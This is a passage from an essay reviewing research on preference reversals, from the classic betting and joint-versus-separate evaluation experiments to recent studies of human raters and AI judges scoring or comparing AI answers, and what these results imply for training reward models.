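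This view leaves many pairs undecided, and each new way of asking can only add to them. Suppose a developer asks about every pair in several ways, and each way independently reverses the usual majority 10% of the time. Then 82% of pairs would have the same winner under two ways of asking, 59% under five, and 35% under ten. The pairs with a consistent winner are also likely to be the easy ones, so a reward model trained only on them would learn little about the contested cases.

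Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule gives little guidance when choices conflict severely. They allow an analyst to exclude choices that a person made while misperceiving the options. In their example, American pedestrians in Britain look left and step into traffic coming from the right, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

In the three-answer example, the rater chooses each answer some of the time, so applying the rule's "never" to single judgments would leave every pair undecided. We instead apply it to the majority choice in each situation. We also assume that the rater usually picks S when all three answers appear together, and we count the higher of two separate ratings as a choice.

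| Evidence | Comparisons that hold | Undecided | Answers with nothing above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | S over D, D over M, M over S | none | none |
| Pairs and the three-way choice | S over D, D over M | M and S | S |
| Pairs, the three-way choice and the ratings | D over M | M and S, S and D | S and D |

If the rater only compares pairs, the rule reproduces the cycle, because the rater has never chosen from all three answers. The three-way choice breaks the cycle because it contradicts M's win over S. If the rater had picked M from the three, no answer would rank above M. The result therefore depends on a three-way choice, which the standard pipeline doesn't include.

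When the developer adds the ratings, only one of the three comparisons remains usable. The developer can train the model to prefer D to M but has no grounds for ranking S against either. If a fact check shows that the rater missed D's slip when rating it alone, the developer can exclude those ratings because they rest on a misperception. S then ranks above D again, and only the order of M and S remains undecided.

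## Does the way of asking change what people prefer?

If different ways of asking regularly produced opposite rankings, a developer who kept only the comparisons on which they all agree would have little to train on. Psychologists first measured how often such reversals happen by using bets, because they can state the odds exactly and pay people according to their answers. In these experiments, one bet gives a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and another gives a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. Their average payouts are similar, at $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, most name a higher price for the riskier bet.

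### Choosing bets and pricing them

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern before they observed it. They had found in earlier work that choices depended mostly on the odds and prices mostly on the amounts, so they built pairs of bets in which the two would conflict. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between bets such as a 99% chance of $4 and a 33% chance of $16, with a small loss otherwise. About an hour later, the students priced each bet separately, and 127 of them asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

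These students weren't indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings for choosing the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later priced it below the long shot and 3.06 when they priced it above.

The second experiment asked for the highest price people would pay for a bet instead of the lowest price they would accept. This lowered prices for long shots and made reversals less common. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. They made each choice three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last one. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet at that offer if it was at least the student's price. With this procedure, naming a price above or below the bet's real worth can only lose money.

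The table gives shares of all the pairs in each experiment.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Chose safer, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 51.0% | 11.6% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 53.2% | 38.8% | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 57.1% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 4.8% |

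In all three experiments, people chose the safer bet more than half the time but priced the riskier bet higher more than half the time. Random errors that flip people's true preferences less than half the time can't produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested an early version of the noise view, in which a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet and people make errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also required impossible values.

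The researchers then confronted 11 of the 14 students with their reversals. If a student resisted, the interviewer described a money pump. A student who chooses the safer bet but prices it at $8 and the long shot at $12 would buy the long shot for $12, swap it for the safer bet, sell that for $8 and end up $4 poorer. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their feelings. The interviewers became more directive as they went on, so some of the changes may reflect pressure as much as second thoughts.

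### Real money and repetition

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in 1973 with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, and the reversals appeared there too. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott introduced stronger incentives and stricter controls, expecting the effect to vanish or at least shrink a great deal, but the reversals persisted (Loomes and Pogrebna, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, 2017). *Preference Reversals* (2010) concludes that the incentives in these two studies changed the overall rate of reversals very little.

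Markets have done more to reduce preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people bid for the bets in repeated auctions. The usual pattern of reversals appeared in the first round but was gone by the fifth. When people priced the bets individually, their first answers were similar to those in the auction, but by the fifth repetition they were different. Experience can therefore bring prices into line with choices, at least when it includes other bidders and feedback, which people don't get when they judge an unfamiliar item once.

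### Cycles or mispricing

A reversal between choices and prices has two possible explanations. The first is that the person's choices form a cycle that includes cash. Someone who prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $9, and $9 to the safer bet would truthfully price the long shot above $9 and the safer bet below it. The second is that the choices contain no cycle but the prices disagree with them, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Theories of choice that permit cycles, such as regret theory, can account for the first case but not the second.

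Tversky and colleagues designed their experiment, first published in 1990, to tell the two apart. People chose between the bets and priced each one, as before, but they also chose between each bet and a sure amount of cash that the researchers had fixed in advance. The standard reversal made up 45% of the responses and the opposite one 4%. In 620 of the standard reversals, the cash amount fell between the two prices, and the extra choices then show what went wrong. Suppose someone chose the safer bet but priced it at $8 and the long shot at $12, and the cash amount was $9:

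| $9 or the safer bet? | $9 or the long shot? | Diagnosis | Share of the 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | Long shot | The choices form a cycle | 10% |
| $9 | $9 | The long shot is overpriced | 65.5% |
| Safer bet | Long shot | The safer bet is underpriced | 24.5% with the row below |
| Safer bet | $9 | Both prices are wrong | |

In the second row, the person chose $9 over the long shot but asked for $12 to sell it. Their three choices fit a single ranking, with the cash first, the safer bet second and the long shot last. Nine in ten reversals were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that the preference changed with the way of asking, and most of those happened because people overpriced the long shot.

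Loomes and Pogrebna raise two objections. The first is that participants' payment came from playing either the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered. This avoided any misunderstanding of the random-offer procedure, but it also gave people no reason to name accurate amounts, so "overpricing" is a strong word for what they did. The second objection is that a fixed cash amount reveals a cycle only if it falls in the right range, which differs between people. This matters less for the 620 cases than for the experiment as a whole, because if the two prices were accurate, any amount between them would expose the cycle. A large pricing error could still hide a small cycle.

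### Why prices favour the long shot

According to Tversky and colleagues, the cause is scale compatibility: people give a feature more weight when they have to answer in the same units. A price is in dollars, so the prize counts for more when people price a bet than when they choose one. Contingent weighting models express this by letting the weights depend on the task. A simple version gives each bet the score

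ln(probability) + w × ln(prize)

where w is higher for pricing than for choosing. For the safer bet in the opening example, the two logarithms are −0.251 and 2.303. For the long shot, they are −2.485 and 4.605. A sure amount has a probability of 1, so its score is w times its logarithm, and the formula also gives the amount of cash that each bet is worth under a given w. The weights below are invented.

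| Task | Score of the safer bet | Score of the long shot | Worth in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, w = 0.8 | 1.59 | 1.20 | $7.30 and $4.48 |
| Pricing, w = 1.2 | 2.51 | 3.04 | $8.11 and $12.61 |

The order switches when w passes 0.97, although the bets and the person's knowledge of them stay the same. The higher weight raises both prices, but it raises the long shot's price much more because its probability is so low. The example also produces the most common pattern in the 1990 data, since this person would take $9 over either bet but ask $12.61 for the long shot.

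Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was unrelated to how many chose the safer bet (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss and 34% when it had the smaller one. People also look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they name a price.

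Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed, more specifically, that people pricing an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust down for the odds, but not far enough. One student defended his price for a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by noting that he had asked for less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance was much lower than half, the student said he had considered the odds when choosing but only the points when pricing.

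If preference reversals come from answering in dollars, they should also appear when the options carry no risk, and they should disappear when people answer in other units. Tversky and colleagues tested both predictions with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. About three quarters of the choices favoured the earlier payment. When people stated how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, about three quarters of the answers put a higher value on the later, larger one. When people rated how attractive each payment was, the ratings agreed with the choices. So judgments on a scale don't always conflict with choices. They conflicted here because the cash scale used the same units as one feature of the options, the size of the payment.

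### Side by side or one at a time

In the betting experiments, people chose between bets they saw together but priced bets they saw alone, so both the question and the presentation changed. One participant said his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". To isolate the effect of comparison, Hsee (1996) kept the question the same in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* and varied only whether people saw one option or both.

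In one study, students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and said how much they would pay. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. This second difference was weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, but the shift between the two ways of judging was far too big to be chance.

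Hsee explains the result by evaluability, which is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. A torn cover is easy to judge this way. But few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number hardly affects their offer when they see one dictionary alone. Seeing both dictionaries together makes the difference in entries obvious.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off by making one option better on everything that should matter. One vendor served 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. In another study, one dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and a 40-piece set had the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. The table shows the average amounts people would pay, along with the salaries that students offered two job candidates in the 1996 paper.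 One candidate had written 70 programs in the language the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ounces, underfilled cup | $1.85 | $1.66 |
| 7 ounces, overfilled cup | $1.56 | $2.26 |
| 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $32.03 | $23.25 |
| 24 intact pieces | $29.70 | $32.69 |
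| 70 programs, lower grades | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, higher grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Each person in the separate groups saw only one serving, so the order reversed between groups without anyone knowingly preferring less ice cream to more. The changed way of judging explains this much better than a difference in taste between the groups, like the one among the raters who disagree about S, D and M. A difference in taste is unlikely because the same kind of reversal appears in study after study with students from the same universities.

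*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a more direct test of the explanation. In it, 294 students rated an applicant from one score on an unfamiliar exam. Among students given no further information, ratings barely rose with the score, from 5.1 out of 10 for 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, ratings rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

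The same kind of information can remove a reversal. Two CD players differed in capacity, which people could judge easily, and in a measure of distortion that few of them understood. In one version of the study, students learned only that less distortion was better. In the other, they also learned the range found in players on the market:

| Information about distortion | Way of judging | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
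|---|---|---|---|
| None | Together | $228 | $204 |
| None | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Market range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Market range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, those who saw only one player produced the same order as those who saw both. This is good evidence that missing information caused this reversal, but other reversals of this kind may have different causes. In an earlier study that Hsee and colleagues review, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements directly, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People had all the facts about the money in both conditions, but unfairness mattered more to them when they rated settlements one at a time. A person might reasonably stand by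 either answer.

This makes it hard to say which way of judging a developer should trust. People notice more when they compare products side by side, and they are more likely to recognise the better one. But Hsee points out that people usually consume one product at a time, so separate judgments may predict their satisfaction better. In his example, a novelist asks a critic to compare two versions of a book. The critic may recommend one even though readers, who will see only one version, would have enjoyed the other more. Most chatbot users also see only one answer, which is a reason to judge tone or style one answer at a time. This reasoning works poorly for facts, because a user who enjoys the detailed answer D without noticing its slip is still misinformed.

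### The reply from random choice

Defenders of stable preferences have a better reply than the simple error model that failed in 1971. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, and the variation need not be symmetrical. Someone unsure what the two opening bets are worth can't sensibly price the safer one above $10, but could price the long shot at almost anything up to $100. Uncertainty can therefore raise the long shot's price further, and its average price may exceed what the person would usually accept for it.

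Random variation can also make orderly preferences look cyclic. Loomes and Pogrebna give an illustration with a person who is, on average, indifferent between a long shot, a safer bet and a certain sum of money. The person's view of the long shot varies more from day to day. Now offer a somewhat larger sum. The person still picks the long shot over the cash 27% of the time but the safer bet over the cash only 7% of the time, and is equally likely to pick either bet over the other. The chance of preferring the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safer bet and the safer bet to the long shot is

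0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6%

while the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 2.6%. A researcher who saw five times as many cycles in one direction might well conclude that people's preferences are cyclic, when in this case they aren't.

Loomes and Pogrebna used repeated choices to estimate how much 101 people valued two bets, a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. Each person chose four times between each bet and each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, with these questions scattered among others. They also chose between the two bets eight times. The more often someone took a bet over the cash, the higher its estimated value to them. Taking a bet 16 times out of 36, for instance, implies a value of about £7.50.

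Values estimated this way mostly agreed with direct choices. People chose the safer bet 83% of the time, and its median estimated value was a little over £9, against £7 for the long shot. Only 10 of the 101 people had estimated values that strictly contradicted their usual choice. But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked for prices directly, under a procedure that rewarded accuracy, the same people strongly showed the usual reversal. Their prices exceeded their choice-based values for both bets, as the weighting formula predicts. In the 1990 experiment, people had underpriced safer bets to some extent, which the formula doesn't predict.

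In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) didn't ask people to price a bet. They gave people cash and asked what chance of winning a prize would make them willing to trade it for a bet. Reversals became less common when people answered in probabilities. A model in which the chance of a mistaken choice depends on the bets' prizes and odds could explain the remaining reversals. On this evidence, response mode and random choice together can explain the effect.

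That is a weaker defence of the noise view than it first appears. The random-choice model doesn't include the response mode, so half of the explanation relies on a failure of procedure invariance, which the noise view needs to avoid. Collins and James also estimated each person's attitude to risk separately under each procedure, and the estimates were uncorrelated, although how randomly people answered did carry over. Fewer reversals also didn't mean better decisions, since a procedure can lower the rate just by resembling choice more closely, and groups of answers with fewer reversals could contain more errors of other kinds.

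### What the bets and dictionaries do to the four views

The noise view can't explain why prices and choices disagree in these experiments, because the majority switches sides when only the question changes. It does explain choices alone rather well. The people in the repeated-choice experiment behaved much as if each bet had one value to them and their choices varied around it. There are exceptions, such as the cycles that Tversky produced in 1969 with bets designed to cause them. Still, a developer who asks every question in the same way may see little sign that the way of asking matters.

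Reversals that disappear when people get the missing information support the bias view, as do cases where one option contains everything good about the other. The betting results support it less than the word "overpricing" suggests. Tversky and colleagues checked the prices using only choices, so their results show that choices agree with each other and that prices disagree with them. Someone who trusted prices could just as consistently say that people undervalue long shots when they choose. As with the coffee mugs, the answers alone don't show which response is wrong.

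Only a tenth of the diagnosed reversals in the betting data involved a cycle of the kind emphasised in the signal view. A model that predicts each pair directly would therefore have missed the other nine tenths unless it also took the elicitation mode as an input.

The evidence supports the validity view's claim that preferences are constructed, but gives almost no support to its claim about non-attitudes. People who reversed had expressed strong preferences, and their answers shifted in the direction researchers had predicted, which guessing can't explain. Nine of the eleven students who were shown that their answers conflicted revised at least one, so many of them apparently had no settled ranking of the two bets until they had to produce one. A defender of the bias view would say that they already had a ranking and were correcting a mistake.

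An experiment that could decide between the views would have the same people judge the same pairs in three ways: choosing between two options on one screen, rating both on one screen, and rating each alone. The first two differ only in whether people choose or rate, and the last two only in whether the options appear together. People would repeat each judgment several times so that shifts could be separated from random variation. Half of the participants would also receive information that is hard to work out from one option alone, such as a typical range or a list of factual errors. At the end, everyone would see their own conflicting judgments and say which, if any, they wanted to withdraw.

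| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Noise | The same option leads in all three conditions, by different margins |
| Bias | The lead changes, except among people who have the missing information |
| Signal | The lead changes even with full information, and people stand by both verdicts |
| Validity | Verdicts are unstable from one repeat to the next, or the final one depends on how the researcher words the last question |

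The interviewer would have to ask the last question in several neutral wordings, without pressing for an answer. Otherwise, a participant who gives in to the interviewer would look just like one who has recognised a mistake.

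## Do people who rate AI answers reverse their preferences too?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran part of such an experiment with AI answers. They found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but most of these mismatches involved a tie rather than a reversed preference.

### The 500 comparisons

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen online workers rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same answers in 500 pairs and either picked the better one or marked them "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis pooled three of their judgments. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner.

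The last column below shows what would happen if ratings and comparisons were unrelated but each method still produced the same number of wins and ties.

| Result for the pair | People | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same verdict | 40.6% | 33% |
| Only one method gives a tie | 45.0% | 46% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 20% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its detailed results list that as the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the same tasks. Ties were common partly because workers rated about 80% of the answers above 4, so most scores fell on three points of the scale. Outright reversals made up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner.

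Workers also disagree when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting a match as 1 and a tie on only one side as 0.5. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so switching from comparisons to ratings produced about as much disagreement as switching to another worker. Pooled verdicts should be steadier than one worker's, though, so these figures may understate the effect of the method. Still, the reversed pairs look like close calls, since their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both methods picked the same winner.

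When the researchers collected ratings for both answers together, the implied winner differed from that of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. They suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see a pair. But they didn't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have differed from the first, so the 58% may also be mostly noise.

### Detail and accuracy

The table above can't show whether the reversals mostly go in one direction, for example with ratings favouring the more detailed answer and comparisons favouring the more accurate one, because it labels the answers in each pair only as first and second. The totals could have been the same even if the ratings had favoured the more detailed answer in every reversed pair.

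Bansal and colleagues report that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons, which is how the rater in the three-answer example treats D and S. Their evidence is written explanations for 50 pairs, but two of the examples they publish show the opposite pattern. In one, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules. Most of the workers who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them called its rival "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who rated the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7 and its rival 4, because the longer one broke more of the rules. In the other example, all three workers who compared the answers chose one for its detail, while raters marked it down for copying the source text. Across the larger dataset, winners and losers of human comparisons had the same average length, 49.5 words. The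 study therefore doesn't establish which qualities each method favors.

### Does each method favour its own model?

The researchers also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both provided by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, in percentage points.

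| Reward model's training data | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of data. With human judges, the evidence for this is convincing only for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons did much better in comparisons, but the 0.7-point difference in the ratings could easily be chance.

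The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge and the reward models were smaller. The model trained on ratings led 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave ratings, and the model trained on comparisons led 47.3% to 43.9% when it made comparisons. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models may have learned its tendencies in ratings and comparisons. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same judge and method could mistake a closer match to those tendencies for better answers.

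### Lawyers, scores and length

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used experts and more capable models in a newer study, *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. For each of 30 tasks, 51 lawyers either scored the answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
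|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Both methods favoured the better answer, so the lawyers didn't reverse their preferences. Comparisons separated the levels more clearly than rubric scores did, and the gap between the methods grew when the researchers pooled judgments. For a typical task, the pooled comparisons put the three levels in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, while the rubric scores were only weakly correlated with that order (0.15). About three quarters of the scores on individual criteria were the same for both answers.

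However, the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would cut the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's result. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where a longer answer can cover more exceptions.

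In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, experts also agreed with each other more when comparing than when scoring in 14 of 15 groups of judgments. Greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, though, since experts can share a bias.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Developers can also ask people what they value in general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers. Before chatting, participants scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The survey didn't mention length, but the ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusals as with the researchers' text-based measures of the surveyed qualities.

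Part of this apparent conflict between stated and actual preferences came from the measures. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers whose text scored higher on the researchers' measure of it. For example, someone can sincerely want informative answers and judge informativeness partly by length.

Specific requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. But personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. Chen and colleagues had about six conversations per person, so they couldn't estimate individual tastes well.

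### Wording and order

People can pick different winners from the same pair of answers when asked different questions. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%, so in at least 53.7% they preferred the answer that seemed less human. The two questions ask about different things, so this isn't a preference reversal, but it shows the risk of substituting one question for the other. People also answered both questions on the same screen, so their response to one may have influenced their response to the other.

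There is less evidence on equivalent wordings. In a survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of reworded prompts, and average ratings shifted by 17.7 points out of 100. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

The effect of answer order is harder to study in people than in AI systems, because people remember what they have read. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, gives this as its reason for not testing human annotators and calls for others to solve the problem. One solution is to show each order to a different, randomly chosen group of raters, so that no one sees a pair twice. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the order. This measures the average effect but doesn't identify which raters would have changed their choice.

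### AI judges

AI systems that score or compare answers show the same mixture of ties, noise and reversals. Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 42,000 pairs. It favoured opposite answers when scoring and when comparing in 8.9% of them, and gave a tie in only one of the two modes in another 49.1%. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% to 37% of pairs for four models from 2024, counting one-sided ties as conflicts. Scoring out of 100 instead of 5, and averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced this to between 15% and 29%.

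A more recent model also lost information when it scored answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs in both ways:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference labels when neither was tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When it compared pairs of answers it had scored equally, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

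Some of the conflict is ordinary variation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five repeated scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same answer. Answer order also has a systematic effect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared machine learning experiments with versions containing a planted flaw, and often picked the sound version in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but not reliably. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies occur mostly in close pairs, which often matter least for ranking.

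### Changing the raters to fit the model

A developer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the reward model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). A vehicle loses one point for each move on an ordinary road and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then chose between short paths, two at a time.

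An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume what people are comparing. They may compare partial return, the points scored during the path shown. Or they may compare regret, the amount by which the moves reduced the best possible final score. Suppose the destination is ten moves away and each coin counts once:

| Three moves | Partial return | Best final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
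| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 | 0 |
| Away from it, collecting a coin | −2 | −2 − 13 + 50 = 35 | 5 |

Partial return favours the coin, while regret favours the direct route. The researchers tried to push people towards one rule or the other in three ways, each with a control group:

| Change | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Choices fitted the intended rule better in both cases |
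| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Choices fitted the intended rule better in both cases |
| Change the question | 9 | Small shifts, statistically significant only for partial return |

Showing the values is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward in advance. The third change replaced the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers chose these alternatives by voting on which seemed most likely to steer people.

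In one follow-up study, people trained to use partial return in the delivery game also applied it in a new game, but training in regret had no clear effect there, perhaps because the training was tiring. Another study used a version of the delivery game with random tunnels. Neither new question significantly moved people towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards the other rule.

The samples were small and selective. The researchers excluded 33 of 60 people from the question study and 19 of 49 from the training study for failing comprehension or attention checks. The statistical tests in the question study compared up to 450 individual choices per group, from only nine people.

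### Better measurement or coaching?

In one respect, these changes improve measurement. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is unclear about whether to judge the points scored or the quality of the driving, and a clearer question lets people answer on the basis the algorithm assumes. The participants' goal stayed the same because the researchers had taught them the point values. In most conditions, rewards learned from these participants' choices also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices.

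But choices that fit the model better don't always give a better reward. Training raters in partial return made their choices fit the partial return model much better, yet the rewards learned from those choices were worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward under partial return. In the new game, training raters in regret didn't improve the fit but did improve the learned rewards.

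Developers usually have no known reward to check against when raters compare AI answers. If a developer taught raters always to choose the longer answer, a reward based on length would predict their choices almost perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing about which answers they preferred. A better fit after raters are trained is therefore not evidence that the reward measures their preferences better. The developer needs an independent check, such as questions with known answers or a later test of whether raters still endorse their choices once they are free to ignore the rule they were taught.

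Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when people judge single chatbot answers, so the method is more relevant to tasks with many steps. They also argue that human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey responses than as observations of stable preferences. They cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system.

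### What the results mean for the four views

The noise view explains people's judgments of AI answers better than it explains their judgments of bets. The majority preference switched in a predictable direction when people priced bets instead of choosing between them, but neither the Alpaca study nor the lawyers' study shows such a switch when people compare AI answers instead of rating them. The lawyers favoured the better answer with both methods, as the noise view predicts. A developer should therefore treat a single mismatch between a rating and a comparison as weak evidence of a reversal, especially when the two answers are close.

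The effect of length is harder to explain as noise and supports the bias view, at least where length adds nothing of value. It also means a developer can't assume comparisons are unbiased just because they recover the intended order more often. A developer can estimate such a bias without knowing the true reward by reversing the length difference, as the legal study did.

The signal view gains little support, because there is little evidence so far that people would stand by both a rating and a comparison that contradict each other.

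The effects of wording support the validity view, though mostly through questions that differ in meaning. When workers could answer "equal", the pooled verdict was also a tie in 31% of comparisons, and an interface without that option would have recorded a winner for those pairs. But a tie can express a real judgment that two answers are equally good, so it doesn't show that the workers had no preference to measure.

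None of these studies had the same people repeatedly rate and compare the same AI answers, so it is plausible but not established that raters would score D above S and still choose S over D.

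## Does any fixed ranking fit people's choices?

A developer who collects only comparisons avoids conflicts between ratings and choices, but the comparisons can still contradict each other. People may choose in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, or change their choice when a third option appears. Testing for cycles requires many repeated choices by the same person, which AI datasets lack, so most of the evidence comes from studies of choices between lotteries or consumer products.

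### Five lotteries

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built five lotteries that he expected to produce a cycle:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each lottery card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked much alike. Tversky expected some people to use a threshold rule, taking the larger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they clearly differ. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 but not one of 4/24 will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. No ranking fits these choices, even though the person applies the same rule every time.

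Such a rule can be sensible. In Tversky's example, an employer cares mostly about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer therefore treats candidates within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one.

Eighteen Harvard students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair, with other lotteries mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of them had majority preferences that formed a cycle in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Given the first four rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that this student would choose a over e 99.7% of the time.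 In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

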